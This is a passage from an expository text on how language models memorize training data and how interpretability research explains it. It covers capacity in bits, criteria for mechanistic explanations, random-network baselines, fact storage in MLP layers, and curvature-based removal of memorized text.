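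The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. A probability of 10^−21 for 50 tokens corresponds to a code length of about 70 bits. Cooper and colleagues therefore also test whether a passage has a shorter code than general knowledge can explain, but they estimate that effect from an unseen book instead of a reference model. Morris and colleagues are right that output must be compared with such a baseline. For a long passage of a novel, though, the baseline probability is so low that reliable word-for-word output is very strong evidence of storage. Morris and colleagues' formula would lead to the same conclusion, provided that the reference model hadn't memorized the novel too.

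### From a total to a list of contents

A total in bits can rule out texts that are too large for a model to store. The first *Harry Potter* book has roughly 100,000 tokens. If a reference model that had never seen the book needed 3 bits per token (an assumed figure), storing it would take about 300,000 bits, which is more than a model with 10,000 parameters could hold.

For a large model, the total is too coarse to show whether a particular book is stored. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold 252 billion bits, and *Harry Potter* would take up about one part in 840,000 of that. Morris and colleagues' two average capacities, 3.51 and 3.83 bits per parameter, differ by about 22 billion bits in a model of this size, enough for 75,000 such books. The total doesn't even rule out that the model has stored all of Books3, which would fit even if the average book took three times as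 many bits as *Harry Potter*. The reason to doubt it is the low extraction rate on random passages, which comes from testing the texts themselves.

Models with almost the same capacity can also store very different texts. Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B differ in size by less than 8%. In the book study, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama, 3.9% for DeepSeek and 5.8% for Qwen.

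The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Lemley and Cooper add that the blur is uneven, because a model may preserve some works almost perfectly and only the gist of others. The size of an image file doesn't show which parts are sharp, but anyone can open the file and look. Researchers still have to infer what a language model has memorized mainly from its output.

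## What makes an account of a model's internals an explanation

Even a complete list of the texts a model has stored would describe the model without explaining it, because the list would not show how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. The same is true of the total amount stored, measured in bits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that a scientific explanation answers a "why" question by closing a gap between what people already believe and what they observe. They connect this with compression. Someone who knows the equation of an idealized pendulum and its starting position can work out where it will be at any moment without a record of its positions. But they add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand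 it. Similarly, a language model can compress its training text very well and still be unintelligible.

### Four criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- It concerns the model itself, meaning the network that turns a prompt into probabilities. An account of why a chatbot searched the web would concern the larger system around the model.
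- It refers to real entities. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off a desk, the account fails because there is no aether.
- It traces a causal chain step by step, without gaps.
- It yields predictions that could fail. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is compatible with any weather at all.

The causal condition excludes the most accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate it with a metal rod that expands when heated. The statement that all metals expand when heated, by an amount that depends on their coefficient of thermal expansion, is true and useful for prediction, but it appeals to a law and leaves out the process. In a causal account, heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and lengthens the rod. The condition also excludes correlations (ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks)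 and purposes (the heart exists to pump blood).

These conditions define a field of research, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't mean them as a ranking. They think other kinds of interpretability are plausibly useful too. An account that fails one of the conditions may therefore still explain something, but it isn't a mechanistic explanation.

### Same answers, different steps

Two programs can add numbers correctly by different methods. One program adds 47 and 38 in columns. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The other starts at 47 and adds 1 thirty-eight times. Both print 85. Someone who has seen only the answers might explain both programs by saying that they add in columns and carry. That explanation gives the right output for both programs but describes the steps of only the first.

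Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and agreement in the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. An explanation of a neural network is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's activations over a stated range of inputs. The difference matters when a program malfunctions. If a fault wipes out the carried 1, the column program prints 75. The counting program doesn't carry, so an explanation of it in terms of carrying would predict a failure that can't occur.

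Few explanations of neural networks meet the stricter standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one from 2023 might, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues explain how a small network does modular addition. The network represents numbers as angles and combines them as rotations around a circle. Other explanations match their models less closely layer by layer, and a model's performance drops noticeably when researchers replace part of its calculation with the explanation.

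In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, point out that comparing layers is difficult because the boundaries between them may not coincide with meaningful steps. A designer can sometimes spread a calculation over several layers or squeeze it into fewer, and researchers have found mechanisms that span several layers. Gauderis and colleagues propose comparing functional parts instead, wherever those lie.

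Explanatory faithfulness assumes that there are definite steps inside the network for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation relies on relativity and works, which would be a miracle if relativity were nowhere near true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle for a network to predict new cases so well if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. They admit that models have memorized some answers and get others from unreliable rules of thumb. The argument gives good reason to think that there is structure to find, but much less reason to accept their further claim that only one account of that structure is correct.

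### Ranking valid explanations

Several explanations can meet all four conditions and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research groups that studied the same small algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. To choose between such explanations, the paper collects "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several schools in the philosophy of science. The table gives the main ones.

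| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation gives a high probability to the observations it was built on |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that rule a lot out |
| Simplicity | It is short, for example when measured in bits |
| Fruitfulness | It also predicts observations that nobody had when proposing it |
| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated |
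| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Hardness to vary | Changing its details makes it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or derives them |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary the most important. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A Greek myth, for example, attributes winter to the goddess Demeter, who grieves while her daughter visits the underworld each year. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is testable and false. But one could also replace Demeter with any other grieving god and predict the same seasons, so nothing about the seasons depends on her in particular. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be replaced in this way.

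Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a score:

score = log2 *p*(observations given the explanation) − length of the explanation in bits

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers the score. Suppose someone adds an exception that takes 20 bits to state and shortens the code for the observations by 8 bits. The score falls by 12, so the exception isn't worth adding. If it had shortened the code by 30 bits, the score would have risen by 10 and the original explanation would have needed revising.

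The most obvious explanation of a model's output is a record of every calculation that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge such a record a valid explanation but not a good one. It meets all four conditions and is even a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it falls short on the virtues because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new.

### Applying the criteria to a bit count

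Morris and colleagues use a model's own probabilities to calculate how many bits it stores, so the result describes the model. This holds only under fixed conditions, because the probabilities also depend on decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random a system's choices are. Morris and colleagues formally define capacity as the most information that a given training procedure can get into a model, whatever the data. Strictly speaking, capacity is therefore a property of a way of building and training models rather than of a single trained model.

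A capacity figure can also be refuted if it comes with a definite claim, such as that models trained under the paper's conditions level off near 3.6 bits per parameter. That claim would be wrong if a million-parameter model stored 10 million bits of random tokens under the same conditions. The same result would not refute the weaker claim that the figure is a lower bound on what a network could hold.

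The figure fails the causal condition because "3.6 million bits" isn't a step in the calculation that leads from a prompt to an answer. It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on the total. To lower it by 200 bits, a researcher would have to change some parameters, and could do so by erasing either a poem or a list of presidents. Which questions the model could no longer answer would depend on which of the two was erased.

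It is harder to decide whether "bits stored" names a real entity. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking by proposing that the part of a network that generalizes is more "efficient" than the part that memorizes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this explanation can be seen as failing the condition, because efficiency is a hypothesized measure and not a thing in the network. Their objection also counts against "bits stored", because a bit count is a measure too, and on ordinary text its value changes with the reference model.

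But stored bits have practical consequences, since someone who has the model can send a memorized text in a shorter message than someone who doesn't. The saving is the same for anyone who uses the same method. With random data, where the baseline is known exactly, the bit count is about as objective as a weight. The bits therefore seem to be a real property of the whole model but not one of its working parts. Since the condition requires entities that can take part in a mechanism, a bit count meets it only partly at best.

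### Explaining by laws and limits

A defender of measurement can reply that the causal condition is too narrow. Physicists explained a great deal with thermodynamics before they could say anything about molecules. For example, an engine that absorbs heat at 600 kelvin and releases heat at 300 can convert at most half of the absorbed heat into work. An inventor whose engine never exceeds 50% efficiency can learn why from this limit, without studying the pistons. A detailed account of the pistons would explain less, because it wouldn't show whether a better design could succeed.

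Philosophers have a model for this kind of explanation. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain something is to deduce it from premises that include at least one general law. A capacity limit fits this pattern:

1. Models of this design, trained in this way, store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.
2. This model has a million parameters, and its training data consist of 14 million random bits.
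3. Therefore, it has stored no more than about a quarter of the data.

This explains why the model can't reproduce the rest, and the explanation would be the same however the model arranges what it has stored. Morris and colleagues explain in the same way why membership inference fails on models with extremely large training datasets.

For such a deduction to explain anything, the general premise has to be more than a coincidence. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Even if true, this doesn't explain why any member was bald. It is no coincidence that a 16-bit parameter can never hold more than 16 bits, because *n* bits can have only 2^*n* different contents. The figure of 3.6 has no such proof, and it changes with the training material and procedure. But it does support predictions about models that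 nobody has trained yet, while the school board's baldness doesn't support predictions about future members.

Bits per parameter therefore resembles the rod's coefficient of thermal expansion, which engineers measure separately for each metal. For steel it is about 12 millionths per degree, so a 100-metre bridge lengthens by roughly 5 centimetres when it warms by 40 degrees, and the builders have to leave a gap. The coefficient explains why a bridge without a gap buckles, but not why steel expands.

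Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept much of this reply. They call the opposition between laws and mechanisms a false dichotomy, because laws can help explain and connect low-level findings. They also complain that mechanistic interpretability has too few laws. They give three of the four methods they assess the lowest mark for lawfulness, and the fourth a middling one. They name Allen-Zhu and Li's research on the "physics" of language models as one project that might supply laws. They concede that detailed mechanisms may not yield higher-level principles, since it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics.

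The comparison with thermodynamics fails because people who call a model a black box are usually asking about its answers, and those depend on more than the total amount stored. If a model had stored one novel instead of another of the same length, the total would be the same, but its answers about both novels would be different. Thermodynamics can ignore the details of a gas because swapping two molecules in a litre of it doesn't change the pressure, which is what the engineer cares about.

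A capacity limit is a law, so it can explain why a model does not hold or reveal more than a certain amount. It can't explain why the model gives a particular answer, and it doesn't explain anything that fits within the limit. The number of bits that a particular model stores explains even less. By itself it is a description, like the temperature of a room, and it explains something only when combined with a law such as the capacity limit.

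### Parts and wholes

Conklin and colleagues, who measure information across a model's activations, give another reason for studying totals. They write that complex distributed systems "are not best understood in terms of their parts alone", and cite the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay *More Is Different* that large systems have properties one can't simply deduce from their components.

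Researchers who look for mechanisms largely agree with this argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks a perfect example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because people understand every part and still don't understand the system. Gauderis and colleagues say nearly the same. The argument therefore works well against someone who studies one neuron or attention head and expects it to explain the whole network.

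It is a weaker argument for totals. Because Conklin and colleagues include the word "alone", their sentence is compatible with studying parts, as long as researchers also study how the parts work together. A total omits that organization, just as a list of parts does. For example, counting every bird in a flock explains how the flock turns no better than watching a single bird does.

Measuring information also doesn't show whether the model uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations represents something, such as the language of a sentence. The pattern must carry information about the language, removing that information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting the pattern for a different language must be able to mislead the model. Measuring information can show whether a pattern passes the first test,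 but the other two require changing the activations and observing the effect.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a sound explanation either. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, testing 10,000 places produces about 500 findings by chance.

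*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from studies of neural networks. The equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing and so has no learned mechanism to discover. Researchers have nevertheless obtained plausible results from such networks with several methods:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, can look just as convincing after someone has randomized the weights.
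- Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property of the input from a network's activations, have recovered grammatical and other information from random networks with surprising accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers.
- Exhaustive searches for mechanisms in toy networks have turned up many incompatible explanations, even when the networks were random.

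The remedy is to apply the same method to many randomized copies of the network and see whether the trained one does better. Cooper and colleagues use the same calculation to test for memorized text, with unseen passages in place of random networks. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold, since a trained network that beats all of them has a *p* of 1/21, or about 4.8%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of this test, each with 100 randomized copies. In one, probes used the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies, although the later layers came closer. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers passed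 the test.

The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word and survives passing through random layers. A third trial used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia-160m. The initial word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. After these representations passed through randomized layers, the share fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the randomized ones, so training had added some geographical structure. The difference between the trained and randomized results measures what the model has computed. Comparing the trained model with guessing would have wrongly attributed the whole result to the model's computation.

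Morris and colleagues' measurement would pass this test, because it would find almost nothing in an untrained network. Such a network has never seen the random sequences, so its average code for them can't be shorter than the 704 bits that uniform guessing needs. The chance that it saves ten or more bits on any one sequence is at most 1 in 1,024. In this respect, counting bits is more trustworthy than some methods meant to give much more insight, though it passes partly because it is meant to show so little.

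### When several explanations fit

Comparing a network with random copies rules out findings that don't depend on training, but it may still leave several explanations of the same trained model. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence could single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most common questions about neural networks' internals are not identifiable, and gives a tiny example.

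A model receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it. The model outputs 1 if either part is 1, so its output always equals *X*. A researcher looks for the mechanism by setting parts to 0 and checking whether the output changes. With B set to 0, the output is still correct, so A appears to be the mechanism. With A set to 0, B appears to be the mechanism. A third explanation is that the model uses both.

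| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | *X* = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation: only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation: both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the model's normal outputs perfectly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple, and both are simpler than the correct explanation. The researcher can find the correct one only by forcing each part to a value it wouldn't normally have.

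It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but not in a large network, where there may be many redundant paths, some of which matter only in certain contexts. Researchers have switched off parts that seemed essential and seen little change because other parts compensated, which they call the hydra effect. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network has a single true internal explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that anyone who wants to find the true explanation needs evidence that could distinguish it from other explanations, but it doesn't say that Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wrong.

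The paper also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. In its example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, then present this as proof that the model computes the concept. The strong argument from measurement has the same flaw. The number of bits a model stores about a set of texts is definite once someone has chosen a reference model and a method of compression. But that number doesn't establish how the model produces its answers, because countless mechanisms are compatible with it.

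### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Gauderis and colleagues use code lengths to compare explanations. Their starting point is

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it

These bits measure the explanation, not what the model has stored. A short explanation that leaves a lot out needs many corrections. Whoever wants the explanation decides how much error to tolerate, then looks for the shortest explanation within that limit. Gauderis and colleagues also require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct approximately what the part does. This rules out correct but useless descriptions, such as calling a part "a mathematical function". A total in bits fails this requirement because nobody can reconstruct any part of a model from it.

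The length of an explanation also depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues put an upper limit on it by adding the lengths of two descriptions. The first covers the model's parts and their connections, and is the same for every reader. The second relates those parts to concepts the reader already has.

Suppose a researcher finds a new way to divide a model into parts, which shortens the model's description from 1,000 bits to 700 (these figures are invented). The new parts are less familiar, so relating them to known concepts takes more bits. A specialist needs 400 bits for this instead of 200, so the total falls from 1,200 to 1,100 and the explanation is better. A newcomer needs 600 instead of 200, so the total rises from 1,200 to 1,300 and the explanation is worse.

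Nobody has a reliable way to measure the second quantity, so it is so far only a term in a theory. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening the description always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. This condition is hard to meet because it requires knowing which models people find easy to interpret.

The purpose matters as much as the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough account may satisfy someone who wants to steer a model roughly, whereas someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a very precise one. But once a person has settled on a question and a tolerance for error, whether an account answers the question is no longer a matter of taste. Developers who ask why their adapter can't learn a whole set of company documents may get a complete answer from its capacity in bits. Someone whose mortgage application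 a model has rejected wants to know which details led to the decision, and the model's capacity doesn't answer that question.

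## How facts and memorized text are laid out in the weights

When a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, training changes some of its parameters. Anyone who wants to correct a fact, or to delete a memorized passage without harming the rest of the model, needs to know which parameters changed and whether they also hold other facts.

### One neuron for each pattern

An MLP layer works in two steps. It multiplies a token's list of numbers by one matrix of parameters, which gives the activations of a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the list. It then multiplies those activations by a second matrix to get a list of the original length. Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that this is almost the same calculation as looking something up in a memory. Each neuron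 has a key, made up of its parameters in the first matrix, and a value, made up of its parameters in the second. The layer compares the token's numbers, *x*, with every key, and adds up the values according to how well their keys match:

output = φ(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + φ(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + …, with one term for each neuron

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The product is large when the lists point in a similar direction. The function φ is fixed and might, for example, turn negative numbers into zero.

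Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key matches one or more patterns in the text, and that its value represents the tokens that tend to follow. For instance, one neuron's key might match phrases about the French government, and its value might make "Paris" more likely. The layer would then hold one memory per neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives this as one interpretation of the layer.

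The formula only writes out what the layer computes, so nobody disputes it, but it is doubtful that each fact has its own neuron. If a model's lists have 1,024 numbers, each neuron has 2,048 parameters, half in its key and half in its value. A fact with a million possible answers carries about 20 bits, so storing one fact per neuron would give about 0.01 bits per parameter. Trained models store around 2 bits of facts per parameter, which is 200 times as much, so each neuron must help to store many facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection more generally in *MLPs are Hebbians*, arguing that if facts were stored in individual neurons, storage would grow more slowly with model size than it does.

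### Many facts in one matrix

Garcia and colleagues instead ask how to build an MLP layer that stores a given list of facts efficiently. The list, which they call a fact set, assigns a value to each key, as a table of capitals assigns Paris to France. Each key and value is a list of numbers. The layer stores the fact set if, for every key, its output has a higher dot product with the correct value than with any other value. A language model chooses its next token the same way, by comparing its final list of numbers with one list for each token in the vocabulary.

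The decoding margin is the correct value's score minus a rival value's score. A layer has stored the whole fact set if every margin is above zero.

The simplest memory of this kind is a Hebbian memory, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. It multiplies each fact's value by its key and adds all the products together in a single matrix. For a query *x*, the memory's output is

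output = (*k*₁ · *x*) *v*₁ + (*k*₂ · *x*) *v*₂ + …, with one term for each fact

This resembles the formula for neurons, but now every fact uses all the parameters. A small invented example shows what can go wrong.

| Fact | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| France is in Europe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Japan is in Asia | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Thailand is in Asia | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the memory holds only the first two facts and the query is France. France's key has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.6 with Japan's key, so the output is 1 × Europe + 0.6 × Asia. Europe's score of 1 is the signal, and Asia's 0.6 is cross-talk, or interference from other facts. The margin is 0.4. Adding Thailand raises Asia's score by another 0.6 to 1.2, so the margin falls to −0.2 and the memory returns Asia for France.

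Garcia and colleagues reduce cross-talk by squaring the dot products between keys. France's match with itself is still 1, but its match with each Asian country drops from 0.6 to 0.36. Asia then scores 0.72 and the margin is 0.28, so the answer is right again. An MLP layer can do this squaring approximately, and building one takes three steps:

1. Fill two matrices with random numbers.
2. Multiply each key by both matrices, then multiply the two results entry by entry. The outcome is a longer list, the key's features.
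3. Multiply each fact's value by its key's features and add up the products for all the facts. The sum is the layer's final matrix.

The dot product of two keys' features, averaged over the random numbers, equals the square of the keys' own dot product. The finished layer requires no training and has nearly the same form as the MLP layers in many current language models, which also multiply two intermediate results entry by entry.

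If the keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that

smallest margin ≥ 1 − *C* × √(*F* log *F* / (*m* × *d*))

where *F* is the number of facts, *m* the number of neurons, *d* the length of each key and value, and *C* a constant. The layer has 3 × *m* × *d* parameters. The margin therefore stays positive if the number of parameters grows in proportion to *F* log *F*, which means that *W* parameters can store on the order of *W* / log *W* facts. When keys or values crowd together, as they do in real models, more parameters are necessary.

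Inside a transformer, an MLP layer needs a margin well above zero because attention never passes it exactly the right key. Garcia and colleagues inserted MLP layers of different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts, behind a frozen attention layer. Some layers recalled every fact when tested with the exact keys, but the whole block still made mistakes until the layer was wide enough to have a larger margin. They prove that a whole block can store facts at the same rate as long as the error from attention stays below a certain limit.

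### The smallest possible number of parameters

No design can do much better than *W* / log *W*, because a layer needs a different setting of its parameters for every fact set it might have to store. With *b* bits for each of *W* parameters, there are 2^(*bW*) possible settings. With *F* facts and *V* possible values for each, there are *V*^*F* possible fact sets. The layer can store any of them only if

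*b* × *W* ≥ *F* × log2 *V*

Storing a million facts, each with a million possible values, takes 1,000,000 × 19.9, or about 20 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that trained models achieve, that requires 10 million parameters. If all 16 bits of each parameter could be used, 1.25 million would be enough. Two million facts, each with two million possible values, need about 42 million bits. This is slightly more than twice as many because each fact has more possible values, which is why the rate includes a logarithm. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, and a list with a pattern, such as one in which every country is in Europe, can take far fewer bits.

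Garcia and colleagues call their construction optimal in the sense that its size grows at the same rate as this minimum, though it may still be several times larger. Their main proof also treats each parameter as an exact number. When they limit the precision, the total number of bits increases by another logarithmic factor.

Garcia and colleagues compared the construction with a 2024 design by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues, which needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters to store the same number of facts. They used the best version of the new construction, which fits its first two matrices to the keys and values instead of filling them at random. The constructed layer still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters to match layers trained in the ordinary way.

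### From a possible design to a trained model

Garcia and colleagues prove that every MLP layer is a Hebbian memory in the sense that, given enough varied inputs, it can be rewritten as a sum over those inputs, each multiplied by the layer's output for it, after a correction for how the features vary together. But the proof works for any parameter values, including the random ones a network has before training, so it can't show that training stores facts by adding them up.

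They also tested the construction on data from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. They ran text through it and recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP layer halfway through the model, then built layers to reproduce up to 16,384 of those input-output pairs. The number of parameters required grew at about the predicted rate, so the design works with the crowded keys and values that real models use. They did not examine whether Qwen's own parameters follow the same design.

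In the blog post *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), Garcia and colleagues construct MLP layers that store facts, so they know exactly how the facts are arranged. They describe this work as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability. Their results establish that an MLP layer can store facts at the optimal rate, which makes it less puzzling that trained models do. Trained layers need several times fewer parameters than constructed ones, so training probably finds a somewhat different arrangement.

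Facts may not all be in the MLP layers either, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored nearly as much without those layers. Garcia and colleagues also found a hint of this. They usually tested a block by swapping in an MLP layer with new facts, so that the attention part couldn't help by memorizing the old ones. Without the swap, blocks of the same size appeared to store two to eight times as many facts.

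Swapping layers is also a way to edit a model. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to complete sentences about 16,384 books and their authors, with the facts in a separate MLP layer that stayed frozen. To change some of the authors, they trained a new MLP layer on the revised list and replaced the old layer with it. They compared this with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which rewrite facts by calculating a small change to the existing parameters. These are the results after changing 10% of the authors.

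| Method | Edited books with the new author | Other books with the correct author | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP layer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

MEMIT left almost all the facts unchanged, including those it should have changed, while ROME made most of the intended changes but ruined nearly all the other facts. A likely reason is that the facts share parameters, so changing one adds cross-talk to the rest. AlphaEdit did much better with fewer edits, scoring 0.924 when 2% of authors changed. The overall score also covers reworded questions.

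The comparison favours swapping, which requires a complete list of the facts in the layer and a model designed to keep them there. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model.

### Sharp and flat directions

Researchers can also start from a trained model and look for the parts of its weights used for memorized text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They sorted the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

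A change usually involves many weights at once, in a fixed set of proportions called a direction. Near a low point of the loss, moving a distance δ in a direction with curvature *c* raises the loss by about ½ × *c* × δ². If δ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in a sharp direction with a curvature of 100, and by 0.01 in a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 2.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorized example tends to be sharp. A model that reproduces an exact string depends on exact weight values, so a small change can spoil the result. But Merullo and colleagues measured curvature over a large sample of text and found that directions used for individual memorized passages are flatter on average than directions many passages share. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each of which depends on its own direction with a curvature of 100. The other 999 passages don't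 depend on that direction, so its average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A direction that helps a little with the grammar of every passage might have a curvature of only 2, but its average is also 2 because every passage uses it.

Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a large model. It depends on every pair of weights, and 7 billion weights have about 5 × 10^19 ordered pairs. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and works as follows:

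1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix, record how the activations going in vary together, and how the error signals coming back during training would vary together.
2. Break each record down into independent patterns and measure the strength of each.
3. Pair every input pattern with every output pattern. Each pair defines one component of the matrix, and the product of the two strengths estimates the component's curvature.
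4. Write the matrix as a weighted sum of these components, from sharpest to flattest.

In OLMo-2 7B, a smaller relative of OLMo 2 32B, memorized text did rely more on the flat components. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the patterns responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### Removing the flat components

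Merullo and colleagues then edited the model by deleting the less sharp components from two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept the sharpest components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature. They tested the edited model on two sets of passages that the original could complete word for word. The first set came from the training data, and the model had to produce 48 tokens after a 64-token prefix. The second set was famous historical quotations, and the model had to produce the last eight tokens.

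| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After removing flat components | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| After Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| After a simpler decomposition (SVD) | 3.0% | 17.5% |

Balanced Subnet uses examples of text that the model should forget to learn which individual weights to switch off. It made the model forget similar passages but left most of the quotations intact. Removing flat components affected both sets, probably because it doesn't target particular passages. Merullo and colleagues still used some memorized passages to decide which layers to edit.

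The simpler decomposition sorts a matrix's components by size and ignores curvature. It did about as well on this model, so these figures give little reason to think curvature is the only way to find the relevant weights. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, where 28% of quotations survived the curvature-based edit, compared with 40% for the simpler method.

The edit also made the 7B model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the average code length from 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token (converted from the paper's perplexity figures). Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorized text completely, and they expect that some of it could return after further training.

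They got a cleaner result with an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of the pictures. It could learn those labels only by memorizing them. The edit reduced the share of these pictures that received the memorized label from 82% to 3.5% and raised the share that received the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also improved, from 67% to 72%. The memorized labels had nothing in common with the rest of the task, so removing them did the model little harm.

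### Between memory and reasoning

Many tasks that language models do lie between plain recitation and pure reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues gave the edited 7B model standard tests, the drop in its scores varied widely from test to test.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93 to 99% |
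| Factual questions without a source text | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3 to 16% |

Factual questions are harder for the edited model when it has no source text, as expected, because it then has to rely on its weights. Its trouble with arithmetic is more surprising, because people think of arithmetic as following rules. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep in three cities, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

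Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in arithmetic performance. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may have a precise method for arithmetic that uses directions few other texts need, so those directions look flat on average. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two. Researchers have found that some networks do calculate, such as a small one that does modular addition, so the drop doesn't show that the model had memorized the answers.

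Facts don't form a single group either. After the edit, accuracy barely changed for relations that are common in text, such as a country and its largest city. For the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the original. This suggests that the edit didn't separate memory from reasoning, since the common facts survived even though a model can't work out a country's largest city by logic.

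Curvature apparently reflects how widely weights are used. Recited passages are at the low-curvature end because each is useful for a single text, and general language ability is at the high end. A common fact can also rank high because many texts depend on it, and a rule can rank low if only arithmetic needs it. The division between unintended memorization and generalization depends instead on what a reference model can predict. A reliable method for adding numbers would count as generalization even if it occupied the flattest directions in the model. So there may be no set of weights that corresponds to the bits in either category.

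### Finding a fact and changing it

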